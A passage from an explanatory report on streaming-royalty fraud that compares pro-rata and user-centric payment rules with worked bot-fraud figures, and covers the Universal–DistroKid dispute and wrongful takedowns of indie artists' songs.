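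Universal and DistroKid both cite counts that don't measure how well DistroKid's checks work. DistroKid says Universal points to only five cases, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that services had not flagged. That count includes only the cases Universal found. The Streaming Integrity Initiative reported that 75.8% of a set of 1,551 AI-made tracks came through DistroKid, roughly twice DistroKid's share of new music. But Universal supports the initiative, and AI-made tracks aren't necessarily fraudulent.

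Pressure on distributors can also hurt honest customers. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) describes musicians' reports that their songs disappeared from streaming services in the weeks after Universal sued. One of them, McGwire, lost six songs. DistroKid told him that one contained an uncleared sample, but the song he had supposedly sampled came out two years after his. Many notices named only Universal as the complainant and offered no way to dispute the removal.

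These were copyright removals rather than penalties for bots. DistroKid said they affected "a very small number of recordings" and followed claims by Universal, which may have made some of the mistakes. But McGwire said he heard nothing from DistroKid until he contacted it. YouTube uploaders can at least contest a removal through a formal procedure, while these musicians had to rely on customer service.

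### Would it help to pay by individual listener?

Under the pro-rata system, a bot account can take far more from the pool than it pays in. A service could instead use a user-centric system, which divides each listener's money only among the artists that listener plays.

Suppose 1,000 people each pay $10 a month and play 1,000 songs, and the service pays out $7 of each subscription in royalties. A fraudster then opens one account and plays their own songs 636 times a day, the rate Smith planned, or 19,080 times in a 30-day month.

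| | Pro-rata pool | Payment by individual listener |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster pays for the account | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Fraudster receives | $131.19 | $7.00 |
| Fraudster's profit or loss | +$121.19 | −$3.00 |
| All other artists receive | $6,875.81 | $7,000.00 |

Under the pro-rata system, the bot makes 1.87% of all plays and takes that share of the $7,007 pool. Under the listener-based system, it can only direct its own $7, however many songs it plays. A thousand bots would therefore lose $3,000.

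Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, call a payment rule fraud-proof if adding fake accounts never earns the fraudster more than the subscriptions cost. They prove that payment by individual listener is fraud-proof and that pro-rata payment is not. They also prove that finding potential fraud under pro-rata is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Services can still catch many bots, because real fraud is often easier to spot than the hardest cases.

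Yu defends the pro-rata system, on the condition that detection is good enough. For an artist with very few real fans, buying bots doesn't pay if the service catches any account that plays more than this number of songs:

average plays per listener × (cost of a fake account ÷ royalties it adds to the pool)

In the example above, that is 1,000 × (10 ÷ 7), or about 1,429 plays a month. An account could play about 48 songs a day without making a profit, while Smith planned on 636 per account. Strict limits would have ruined his plan, but some real people play more than 48 songs a day, and a service would have to avoid punishing them.

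Yu also proves that fraud can't grow forever, because each extra fake play makes every play worth less. But the limit in Yu's model is only mildly reassuring, since at Smith's rate it would allow about 41 fake plays for every real one. Yu also finds that fraud can make incomes fairer by raising the lowest one, but this is because the artists with the fewest fans are the ones who cheat, so an obscure musician who stayed honest wouldn't benefit.

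A thief can also exploit payment by individual listener by hijacking a real subscriber's account. If the owner played 1,000 songs and the thief added 19,080 plays, the thief would collect about $6.65. That is much less than the $131 available under pro-rata payment, but it is still a profit because the thief doesn't pay for the subscription.

Impersonation could pay more under the listener-based system. If a fan plays only ten songs in a month and one is an AI fake on a favourite singer's page, the fake earns 70 cents, compared with about 0.7 cents for one play in the pro-rata example.

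Changing the system would also move money between honest musicians, from those whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen less. Yu suggests combining the two formulas as a compromise. Ghosh and colleagues propose a version of listener-based payment that keeps its protection against bots but makes pay per play more even.

Warner Music agreed to listener-based payment on the streaming service SoundCloud in 2022. Glass told the panel that removing the shared pool discourages fraud. Sinner welcomed such experiments but expected fraudsters to adapt to any new system.
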